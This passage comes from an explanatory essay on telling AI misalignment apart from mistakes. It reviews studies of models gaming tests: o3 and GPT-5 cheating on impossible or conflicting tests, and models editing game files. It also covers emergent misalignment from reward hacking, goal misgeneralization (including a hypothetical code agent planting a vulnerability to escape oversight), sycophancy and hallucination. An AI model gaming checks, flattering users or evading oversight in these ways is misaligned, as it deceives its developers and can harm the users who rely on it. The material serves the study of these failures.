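Like Mythos 5's answers in AISI's replays, o3's answers may have been fresh judgements rather than memories. Its ten identical answers show that it could judge the plan consistently, but not that it had judged the plan this way before acting.

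Another of METR's experiments partly avoids this problem, because METR told o3 in advance what the user wanted. METR added one of four instructions to a task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned a hack in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs. Even when told not to cheat, o3 may not have connected that general ban with its own plan. METR admits that the scientific scenario was contrived, so o3 may not have believed it.

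### Tests that no honest solution can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed some of the doubt about what counts as a hack. They took existing programming tasks, changed the tests to contradict the written instructions, and told models to put the instructions first. Any model that passed the tests had therefore departed from the task. In the delivery example, the instructions might imply a charge of £9 while the test required £12.50.

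A model might sincerely trust that test over the instructions. This explanation is much less plausible in the "conflicting" version, where one test requires £9 and another requires £12.50 for the same order. To pass both without editing them, a model needs a trick, such as writing a function that counts its calls and returns a different answer the second time. Some models did this. A model that writes such code has very likely noticed that the tests contradict each other.

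The table gives the cheating rates for the conflicting version. Short problems ask for a single function, while software projects involve many files.

| Task and instructions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems, loosest instructions | 92% | Over 85% |
| Short problems, strictest instructions | 1% | 33% |
| Software projects, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| Software projects, strict instructions and a way to stop | 9% | 12% |

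The loosest instructions were to follow the written description and pass all the tests, which was impossible. Choosing the tests could be defended on the grounds that they were the best evidence of what the developer wanted. Programmers often face the same choice, and a test is usually more exact than the description it comes with. The strictest instructions were to stop and explain if a test was faulty. Under these, the rate at which GPT-5 passed the tests on short problems fell almost to zero, as we would expect if the model had thought that passing them was acceptable under the looser instructions.

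That explanation fits the software projects less well, because GPT-5 still cheated in over half of those tasks under strict instructions. Giving it a phrase that would end the task and call for a human removed five-sixths of this cheating. The model already had instructions about faulty tests, so the phrase mainly gave it a way to follow them. Without it, the model kept getting reports of failed tests and prompts to try again. Some of the improvement is automatic, however, because a model that stops early has fewer chances to cheat. The phrase also reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

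METR's human testers also give reason to doubt the argument that the score was the best evidence of what METR wanted. They earned more money for higher scores on METR's tasks, but METR knows of only one who hacked a task as the models did. People with similar incentives evidently understood that METR did not want this. The comparison is imperfect because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

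### Hacking more as honesty costs more

*Model Incrimination* concludes that reward hacking is strategic in the most capable ("frontier") models but not in weaker ones. Gerson and Aditya report the same pattern in *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, using an experiment that penalized fair play.

The models played noughts and crosses on a six-by-six board, where four in a row wins, and were told to get the highest score they could. A win earned 10 points, and a draw or loss cost 1. A model could buy hints for *h* points each, or cheat, for example by editing the file that stored the board. Before the official game, it read the game's code, which revealed ways to cheat, and lost a practice game against a perfect opponent. Gerson and Aditya ran each model 20 times at each price and calculated

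*hint-hack ratio = runs with a hint / (runs with a hint + runs with a hack)*

If a run included both, they counted whichever came first.

As the point penalty for hints increased, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro took fewer hints and hacked more. With a penalty of 11 points, winning with one hint leaves a score of −1, the same as losing, and these three models almost never took one. Three weaker models, o3-mini and two sizes of gpt-oss, often still did. The weaker models' choices didn't follow the incentives, so it would be hard to infer from those choices what the models knew about cheating.

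The choices at low prices are more revealing. A model that cared only about points would never buy a hint, because a successful hack earns 10 points and a win with one hint earns 10 − *h*. The frontier models bought cheap hints anyway. They behaved as if hacking had a cost of its own, *c*, and hacked only when

*10 − c > 10 − h*, or in other words when *h > c*

This suggests that the models distinguished hacking from ordinary play. Gerson and Aditya mention a bias against cheating as one possible reason for the difference, but don't claim to have found the cause. A fear of getting caught would have the same effect.

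GPT-5's reasoning gives some idea of what it thought before it acted. Gerson and Aditya restarted one run 200 times just after the lost practice game, and GPT-5 hacked in 43 of the new runs. They published ten summaries of its reasoning from runs in which it expressed ethical concerns and then hacked. In one, it called using the hint program without paying "ethically questionable". In another, it noted that "many puzzles do encourage maximizing scores this way". In some, it also considered whether anyone would detect the hack.

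GPT-5 wrote this reasoning before the official game, so the doubt about memory doesn't apply. The summaries suggest that it thought the developer might object but wasn't sure. Expressing concern had no clear effect on how often it hacked, although this comparison used a single starting point and OpenAI releases only summaries of the model's reasoning. Whether GPT-5 hacked knowingly depends on how sure a model must be to count as knowing, as with Claude Mythos 5's partial belief that its targets were real.

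Other models may think that cheating at a puzzle hurts nobody. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheats egregiously in puzzle environments and that prompts rarely stop it. When the researchers made it play against a human, most of the cheating disappeared. A model that couldn't recognise cheating would have had little reason to behave better with a human opponent. But the result doesn't show whether Gemini thought cheating at a solitary puzzle was allowed or knew it wasn't but minded less.

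### Anthropic's permission experiment

Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, examined what a model learns from hacking and whether this changes if the developer says that hacking is allowed.

The researchers made sure a model knew about some hacks, either by training it on invented documents that described them or by describing them in its prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training process that were open to these hacks. One hack ended the program before the tests ran and falsely signalled success. Another made every comparison come out as equal, so any answer would match the expected one. Once the model had learned to hack, the researchers tested it for unrelated misconduct, such as disrupting a monitor or framing a colleague. The spread of bad behaviour from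 a narrow setting to broader ones is called emergent misalignment.

In the permission version, a technique called inoculation prompting, the training prompt told the model that hacking was acceptable, and training still rewarded the hacks. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%, even though the tests for misconduct didn't include the permission. If hacking without permission had raised the rate of misconduct by 20 percentage points, hacking with permission would have raised it by only 2 to 5 points. Anthropic has since started using the technique to train Claude.

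The rewarded act was the same in both versions, so the difference must come from how the prompt described it. A natural explanation is that a model rewarded for a forbidden act learns to be the kind of model that does forbidden things, while one given permission learns only to use a shortcut. This explanation would require the model to have some information that hacking is normally unwelcome. The explanation would also fit Google DeepMind's rule that an act the developer has sincerely permitted does not go against the developer's intent.

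However, permission may hide the misconduct instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never identified themselves as Hitler without the instruction at test time, but with it they did so almost every time, compared with 31% for models trained without any such instruction. Telling the models *never* to adopt unexpected characters also led them to identify themselves as Hitler in a substantial share of answers. A model that understood the original instruction as permission should have behaved better when told the opposite, so these models had apparently linked the behaviour to the wording.

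Anthropic's model, by contrast, learned from answers it had produced itself, including its reasoning, and both differences probably matter. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using answers it had written itself. After that training, an opposite instruction no longer triggered broader misconduct. The exact training instruction still triggered it in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. In a similar test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning reduced the rate under the exact instruction from 6.3% to 3.1%. So the hidden misconduct may be rarer in Anthropic's models, but tests that leave out the permission can't rule it out.

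In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the study with open models. Their models learned to hack reliably, but the misconduct spread inconsistently. For the permission test, they trained a small model, Olmo-7B, with six versions of the prompt, ranging from asking it to hack to telling it not to, and it learned to hack with all six. It disrupted a monitor and framed a colleague most often with the inoculation prompts, which is roughly the opposite of Anthropic's result.

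This doesn't refute Anthropic, because the researchers trained the model only once with each prompt and found little misconduct to reduce. They also suggest that weaker open models may not associate hacking with wrongdoing as strongly as Claude does. If so, permission to hack would have less effect on them. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results and have not tested it.

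Another of their findings leaves it unclear whether awareness of a hack makes other misconduct more likely. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. With a high penalty, Olmo-32B hacked while its chain of thought described an honest attempt at the problem. Without the penalty, it reasoned openly about the hack and showed more misconduct elsewhere. Hacking might spread further when the model explicitly considers it, but the penalty could also limit the spread directly. In Olmo-7B, the penalty also made the reasoning less faithful, but average misconduct was about the same with the penalty (4.3%) as without it (4.0%).

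The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that describing what the developer allows can affect what Claude learns from hacking. It is much weaker evidence that the model knows it is doing wrong during any particular hack. The experiment measured behaviour after training, and the effect could come from an association between hacking and wrongdoing in the model's pretraining text. A model could have that association without considering, while writing code, whether the developer would object.

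### Has the developer asked for it?

A developer who rewards an act has arguably asked for it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found evidence that training by reward encourages hacking. They compared four pairs of open models, each with one model from before reinforcement learning for reasoning and one from after, in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one setting, a customer service agent could avoid bad ratings by not sending the feedback link to angry customers. In every pair, the trained model gamed the settings more often, a relative increase of 32% to 170%. The increase was much larger in coding tasks, which are common in this type of training.

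The trained models also wrote more often about features that made a task easy to game, such as a score that didn't depend on understanding the question. But the earlier models may have recognised these features too, without writing about them.

More reasoning didn't make models more honest either. All six models in this test gamed the settings more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, though the difference was unclear for three of them. This suggests that hacks aren't mainly reflexes, since longer thinking should help a model reconsider a reflex. But the two Claude models hacked at least as often with no reasoning at all, so some hacks may be habits and others planned.

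Every leading model gamed at least some of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Most of these models date from 2025, so the figures may not describe current models. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biased reasoning, a related problem, had decreased across its production models, and attributed the decrease to changes in training.

A developer can reward a hack it doesn't want, so the reward doesn't show that the developer asked for the hack. If a company pays staff for each new account and some of them open fake ones, few people would accept that the company asked for fraud. The defence that the developer asked for it is more reasonable for a model, which may have little to go on except its rewards. If the model had learned from thousands of rewarded hacks that developers only care about passing tests, it could add the false delivery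 charge in good faith, and the harm would count as a mistake under the short definition. But a model can't rely on this defence if it says beforehand that the developer would object.

The defence also becomes stronger if the developer finds the hack and keeps rewarding it. Anthropic's permission prompt at least brings the developer's stated wishes into line with what it rewards. When a monitor finds a hack, METR prefers to repair the scoring software. It warns that punishing the model could teach it to hack in ways the monitor can't detect, and perhaps to leave the hack out of its reasoning. Investigators would then lose some of their best evidence of whether the model knew.

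## Is a wrongly learned goal a mistake if the model is unaware of it?

Fixing a faulty reward can stop some reward hacking, but an AI system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns an unintended goal that fits its training, then pursues it in new situations where it leads to bad results. Shah and colleagues call this one of two sources of misalignment, alongside specification gaming. Yet the best-known example is a simple game-playing agent that had no information about what its designers wanted beyond the points it earned.

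### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points. The agent was trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

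An agent that always runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate means little without a comparison. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that switched randomly between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind the agent.

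Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. However, the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored the coin completely would have, so the coin may have influenced its behavior slightly.

Langosco and colleagues let their agent pass through the end wall to find out what it was pursuing. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The agent had a "critic", a part that estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin did not noticeably change them. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different wrong goals.

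The agent is competent because it still gets past monsters and obstacles in levels it has never seen. It is wrong because its training never distinguished between two goals. Let *R* be the reward for reaching the coin and *R′* a reward for reaching the right-hand end. On every training level,

*R = R′*

so an agent pursuing *R′* earned full marks. The levels varied in almost every respect except the one that mattered. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it.

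Shah, Varma and colleagues show with a few numbers how a wrong goal can fit the evidence. An assistant learns to book flights by studying Alice's past choices. It gives each flight a score,

*score = a × cost + b × stops + c × night*

where *night* is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and books the flight with the highest score. Alice dislikes cost, stops and night flights, so her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant learns 1, −5 and 2 instead. The table scores one of her past choices and a new choice invented for illustration.

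| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Past: non-stop, night, cost 7 (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Past: one stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Past: one stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| New: non-stop, day, cost 3 | −3 | 3 |
| New: non-stop, night, cost 9 | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights pick the flight Alice chose in the past. In the new case, the assistant books the expensive night flight, the opposite of what she wants.

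### Why the two definitions disagree

Missing a coin harms nobody, but suppose a hospital robot learned in the same way to take medicine to the end of a corridor, because the patient always had the last bed. If the patient then moved to another bed, the robot would drive past it.

Under the short definition, the harm is misalignment only if the robot knows that the patient will go without medicine and that its developer doesn't want this. If the robot is as simple as the CoinRun agent, it has no information about either, so the harm is a mistake. The 2026 restatement gives the same result.

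Under the precise definition, the classification depends on what caused the robot's behaviour. The cause here is a tendency to drive to the end of the corridor, which the robot learned in training. Because that tendency is inside the system and the designers would not endorse it, the harm is misalignment. The patient's move is a fact about the surroundings, but the robot's cameras can see the new bed, whereas in the funeral joke nobody had given the system the crucial information.

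By the same reasoning, Alice's unwanted night flight is misalignment, although the assistant's entire understanding of her is three numbers. The precise definition also applies only to outputs that cause harm, so the robot's deliveries were not misaligned while the patient was in the last bed, even though the robot already had the wrong goal.

### Systems that could describe the intended goal

Four of the seven people who wrote the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization also co-wrote Google DeepMind's 2025 paper. The 2022 definition requires that a system behave as if it had another goal, even though it could easily learn to do the intended task in the new situation. The system doesn't need an internal representation of that other goal or a "desire" to pursue it. The definition therefore covers systems with very different amounts of information about what their designers want.

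One extreme is an agent in a small grid world that collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. It trained only on short games, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Like the CoinRun agent, it had no model of its designers.

Another agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do this by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed the new partner and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could see its negative rewards, so it had evidence that something was wrong. But those rewards were not information about what anyone wanted, so this still looks like a mistake under the short definition.

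A language model can be given its intended goal in words. Gopher, an early DeepMind model, was instructed to evaluate expressions such as *x + y − 3*, asking the user for any unknown values and answering once it had them all. All ten of its worked examples had two unknowns. When an expression had none, the model often asked a pointless question such as "What's 6?" The instruction was in its prompt, but the model may not have connected it with the question it was asking.

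The clearest case of knowledge is a hypothetical assistant that learned, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to book restaurants for Alice's meetings with friends. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, and the assistant persuades her to go to a restaurant by telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. It knows what she wants and works against it, so the harm is misalignment under both definitions, assuming the developer wanted the assistant to follow her wishes.

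Shah, Varma and colleagues expected the worst failures to involve a model deceiving people about what it is doing. They noted that a model has no reason to do this unless it knows its behaviour is unwanted. In their 2022 account, knowledge was therefore a feature of some cases of goal misgeneralization. The 2025 paper's short definition makes knowledge a condition of all misalignment, but the paper still lists goal misgeneralization as a source of misalignment without separating the cases that involve knowledge from those that don't.

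### How the code-writing system comes to know

The 2025 paper's scenario shows how a system could move from one kind of case to the other. Developers train an AI system to write code and reward it according to how many of its pull requests (proposed changes to a program) are deployed. It learns the goal of getting pull requests deployed instead of writing good code. At this stage, it doesn't need to know that the two goals differ, since writing good code is usually the best way to get a change approved.

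The system then learns to take shortcuts, such as writing tests that are easy to pass, when reviewers are unlikely to notice. To do this, it must predict what reviewers will miss, but it could do so without understanding why they would object.

Once the developers trust the system, they give it more permissions and less oversight. It deploys a change containing a hidden vulnerability, which later lets it deploy code without oversight. By this point, if not earlier, the system knows that its goal conflicts with what the developers want, because the plan makes sense only if it expects its overseers to stop it. Under the short definition, any earlier harm from bad code could be a mistake, but harm from the vulnerability is misalignment. Under the precise definition, both kinds of harm are misalignment.

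In a similar story in the 2022 paper, a system's goal is to get people to click the "merge" button on its code. It learns from the internet that researchers are monitoring it and would shut it down if it behaved catastrophically, and only then plans to hack other computers in secret. Its goal stays the same throughout while its knowledge of the people overseeing it changes.

Both stories are hypothetical. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that they had not yet seen goal misgeneralization produce long-term goals. They considered this the most uncertain step toward deceptive alignment and put its likelihood anywhere from very low to plausible.

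### Can models report what they have learned?

A language model may be able to describe the intended goal without knowing that it has learned a different one. If models could report the goals and tendencies they acquired in training, developers could find some wrong goals just by asking.

Early results were encouraging. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found that models trained to predict features of their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small change to a model could make it describe its learned behaviour, but warned that such models might be adopting a "self-aware persona" in particular contexts.

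In February 2026, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff tested whether models notice when training makes them harmful (*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*). They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made the models more harmful in general. They then trained the models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' answers were and asked the models to rate their own harmfulness, both on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

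| Stage | Trivia models: harmfulness | Trivia models: self-rating | Code models: harmfulness | Code models: self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.07 | Near 0 | 0.07 | Near 0 |
| After harmful training | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After corrective training | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 versions of the models, harmfulness and self-rating had a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean that both put the versions in the same order. Nobody had shown the models examples of their own behaviour, so the self-ratings were informative about how training had changed the models.

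The models' self-ratings are weaker evidence of self-knowledge. The researchers did not examine the models' internals, and they acknowledge that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without any introspection. The trivia models had learned to give wrong answers, so a model that still represented itself as harmless might have called itself harmful because that was the wrong answer. This wouldn't explain the code models' ratings, but those models often gave random or irrelevant replies. The researchers scored ambiguous replies as 0.5 in two of the four rating methods, which could have raised the average.

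The corrective training removed less than half of the trivia models' added harmfulness, but their self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14. A developer who relied on the ratings would have wrongly thought the problem was mostly solved.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used a stricter test. They measured how the behaviour of 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, varied across situations in nine evaluations. They then asked the models to predict their own rates of behaviours such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure. When the models saw only a description of each situation, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was only 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.28 with their own behaviour. The models seemed to be describing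 AI systems in general, though they predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for other AI systems. The most advanced models were not significantly better at predicting their own behaviour.

The two studies are compatible, because one compares versions of a model and the other compares situations. Similarly, a person might know that they have become bad-tempered without being able to predict which meetings will make them shout. But Blandfort and Pawar's comparison suggests checking whether the harmful models in the GPT-4.1 study also rated AI systems in general as harmful. If they did, their answers would be less specific to themselves.

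How well a model reports what it has learned also depends on how it is asked. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a small Llama model to avoid five ingredients, including garlic and butter, in its recipes. The share of dishes for which it avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. When asked what it would avoid that a traditional chef would use, the model named an average of 0.48 of the five before training, and 0.16 or 0.07 afterwards, depending on the training method. But when it was asked which ingredients it would use, its answers matched its later recipes 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for guesses based on how often it avoided each ingredient.

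The model was therefore much better at indicating what it would do than at listing its rules. It may have struggled with the list because training had discouraged it from writing the ingredients' names. It also became much less likely to mention them when describing what a professional chef would use. A model's failure to name a learned tendency is thus poor evidence that it lacks information about that tendency.

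### What each label would cost

If developers call an unaware wrong goal a mistake, they may leave it to ordinary testing. Testing works well if it includes the right situation. At the success rate Armstrong and colleagues measured, the chance that their agent would miss at least one coin in ten levels with moved coins is

*1 − 0.5913¹⁰ ≈ 99.5%*

But even a million levels with the coin at the end would not reveal the wrong goal. Testers would find it only if they thought to move the coin, and real training has many features that nobody thinks to vary. Shah, Varma and colleagues give the example of the absence of a pandemic or a major war. Making the system more capable, the main remedy for mistakes, wouldn't help either, because the system would still pursue the wrong goal and would reach it sooner.

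If developers call a wrongly learned goal misalignment, they are more likely to change what the system learns, which worked in CoinRun. In the replication by Shah, Varma and colleagues, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The label could also lead developers to pay for monitoring and access controls designed for an untrusted insider, which would be mostly wasted on an agent that isn't hiding anything and will fail openly in any test that moves the coin.

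When a model is unaware that its goal is wrong, the sensible response is therefore to retrain it as if it were misaligned, without treating it as an adversary. Armstrong and colleagues show that this correction can require very little information. Their proprietary method let an agent explore new levels without rewards and work out two possible goals. A person then chose between two pictures, one for each goal. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A single answer could help because the agent didn't know which goal was intended. Telling the imaginary assistant again that Alice wants a video call would change nothing, because it already knows.

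## Are flattery and invented facts misalignment or mistakes?

A model can also say false things because training taught it to please people. Shah and colleagues list sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate, as an example of misalignment. In the experiment they cite, users said whether they liked an argument and asked a model to comment on it. The model's assessment matched the user's view 80% of the time.

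Shah and colleagues suggest two intrinsic reasons for flattery. The people who rated answers in training may have favoured answers that matched their own views, which would make their ratings an incorrect input. Part of the model may also infer how the user feels about an argument and adjust the assessment to fit, while the model is "not evaluating whether or not the argument is correct". In that case, the model would not be hiding its own verdict, because it would not have formed one.

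Other sycophantic models might have one. Suppose a user who takes a blood thinner writes that ibuprofen is safe for them and asks a model to confirm it. The combination can cause dangerous bleeding, but the model agrees.

| What happens inside the model | Short definition | Precise definition |
|---|---|---|
| It registers the danger and agrees anyway | Misalignment, if it is also aware that its developer would object | Misalignment |
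| The user's opinion changes its judgement, so it concludes that the drugs are safe together | Mistake | Misalignment |
| It never assesses the claim and simply matches the user's view | Mistake | Misalignment |

The precise definition gives the same result each time because a tendency to agree with users is inside the model and the model's designers would not endorse it. A probe can also find such a tendency. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trained probes on separate parts of a model to predict sycophantic answers, then used what the probes had learned to steer the model. But a probe that predicts agreement doesn't show whether the model had the right answer, and the short definition depends on that.

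### Does a sycophantic model have the right answer?

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for the right answer in the attention heads of twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Attention heads move information between different parts of a text. Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output changed when a user's opinion on a trivia question was wrong rather than right, then ranked them again using true and false statements about different facts, with no user involved. In the median model, 67% of the top heads were the same in both rankings.

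Pandey then silenced the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The model's rate of sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. These heads therefore seem to help the model stand up to a mistaken user, and it can still judge statements without them. (Accuracy was also unchanged in Qwen3 8B, but it was 50% both times, about what guessing would achieve on a balanced true-or-false test.)

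Pandey concludes that sycophantic models register the error and agree anyway. But Pandey averaged over all prompts in which the user was wrong, not just those where the model gave in, so the evidence about sycophantic replies is weaker. The heads might carry a strong error signal when the model resists and a weak one when it agrees. If so, some sycophantic replies would come from a failure to detect the error.

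A comparison of two Meta models gives Pandey's conclusion some support. Llama 3.3 70B has the same base weights as Llama 3.1 70B but different later training, and its sycophancy rate was 3.5%, compared with 39% for the older model. The share of top heads common to both rankings changed much less, from 79% to 71%. This fits the idea that the older model could already detect false claims and that the new training mainly changed how the model responded to them.

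In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found something closer to a change of judgement. They gave seven models four-option multiple-choice questions, each accompanied by a user's incorrect opinion. On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

The researchers used the logit lens, which estimates the answer a model would give if it stopped processing at a particular layer. When the prompt to Llama 3.1 8B contained no opinion, these estimates came to favor the right answer in the middle and later layers. When the prompt included the user's opinion, they never strongly favored the right answer. Replacing the model's activations in a late layer with those from the same question without the opinion substantially reduced the sycophancy.

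Reasonable persuasion is unlikely to explain why models agree with users. A model that treats the user's opinion as evidence should be swayed more by a professor than by a beginner, but claims of expertise changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4% in any model. The wording mattered more, since "I believe" produced more agreement than "they believe".

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The logit lens shows which answer a model favours, not everything its activations represent, so the activations could contain information that the user is wrong even if the model never favours the right answer. By the earlier distinction, that information would be active but not used.

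Models that reason before answering may start without any settled tendency to agree. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), researchers used activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning to predict

*log [P(correct answer) / P(user's wrong answer)]*

This is zero when the model considers the two answers equally likely and negative when it considers the user's more likely. Probes that used only the prompt's activations predicted sycophancy with 55–68% accuracy, not far above chance. Probes at key sentences in the reasoning were 8–18 percentage points more accurate. A model that reasons its way to agreeing with the user resembles the models that reinterpreted their rules to justify breaking them, and it may believe its conclusion by the time it answers.

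These findings all concern facts, but Shah and colleagues' scenario is about the quality of an argument. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on factual sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 91% on new factual cases but only 61% on matters of opinion. In Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 98% and 91%, so the two types of sycophancy have more in common in some models than in others. Pandey also found that agreement on opinions used many of the same heads but a nearly unrelated pattern of activations. Evidence that a model detects a false claim about Australia's capital therefore doesn't show that it detects the flaws in an essay it praises.

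### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it began to reverse the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

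The company thinks the problem came from several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of these changes was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Under the precise definition, any resulting harm is misalignment, because the cause was a faulty reward and OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Under the short definition, the harm is misalignment only if the model knew it was, for example, encouraging a bad decision. OpenAI's account contains no evidence about what the model knew, and the company didn't need any to restore the previous version.

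The episode also suggests that ordinary testing can miss faults even in a system that isn't hiding anything. The updated model did not behave better in tests than it did after launch. Some expert testers thought it seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before launch, and the users who tried the model liked it. A trial that measures users' approval is poorly suited to detecting excessive approval-seeking. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

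### Why models invent facts

Confabulation, which most researchers call hallucination, means stating invented content as fact. A model may do this because it lacks the correct information, has it but fails to produce it, or is uncertain and guesses.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A model can't work out a birthday from general patterns, so it must have learned the date to answer correctly. Under certain assumptions, the share of such facts for which a newly pretrained model invents answers should be at least as large as the share that appears only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, for example, the model should get at least 20% wrong.

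The same model also failed when it had the information. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in all ten trials. The word was in the question, but language models process text in chunks such as "EEP" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

A model can favour the right answer partway through its processing and then give the wrong one. Pandey describes an experiment by Halawi and colleagues in which models saw several falsely labelled examples before classifying a new one. The middle layers favoured the correct label, but later layers copied the false pattern. Unlike the triage model, which missed hazards that its activations revealed, these models had a reason to answer wrongly, because the examples implied that the user wanted the false labels.

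On an ordinary reading of the short definition, errors like these are mistakes unless the model was aware of both the right answer and the harm. The precise definition is harder to apply to the birthday, because a probe can't find a fact the model doesn't have. But if the model has information that it doesn't know the date, a probe could find that.

### The incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because developers grade them like students in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

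They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t/(1 − t)* points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

*p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)*

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows the average score under three grading schemes. "I don't know" always scores 0.

| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Threshold 50%, penalty 1 | Threshold 75%, penalty 3 |
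|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

(The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure should answer under the first two schemes and decline under the third.

Training can create the same incentive directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, note that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards doesn't penalise guessing and often makes models invent more answers in other areas. They had models state their confidence and added a reward based on the Brier score, the squared difference between that confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Under this score, a model does best by reporting its real chance of being right. For example, a model with a 20% chance averages a penalty of 0.16 if it says 20%, but 0.65 if it says 90%.

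This argument explains why training would favour guessing, but not what a model is aware of when it guesses. Training could teach a model to give a plausible date whenever someone asks for one, without the model registering that it is unsure.

### Do models have information about their own uncertainty?

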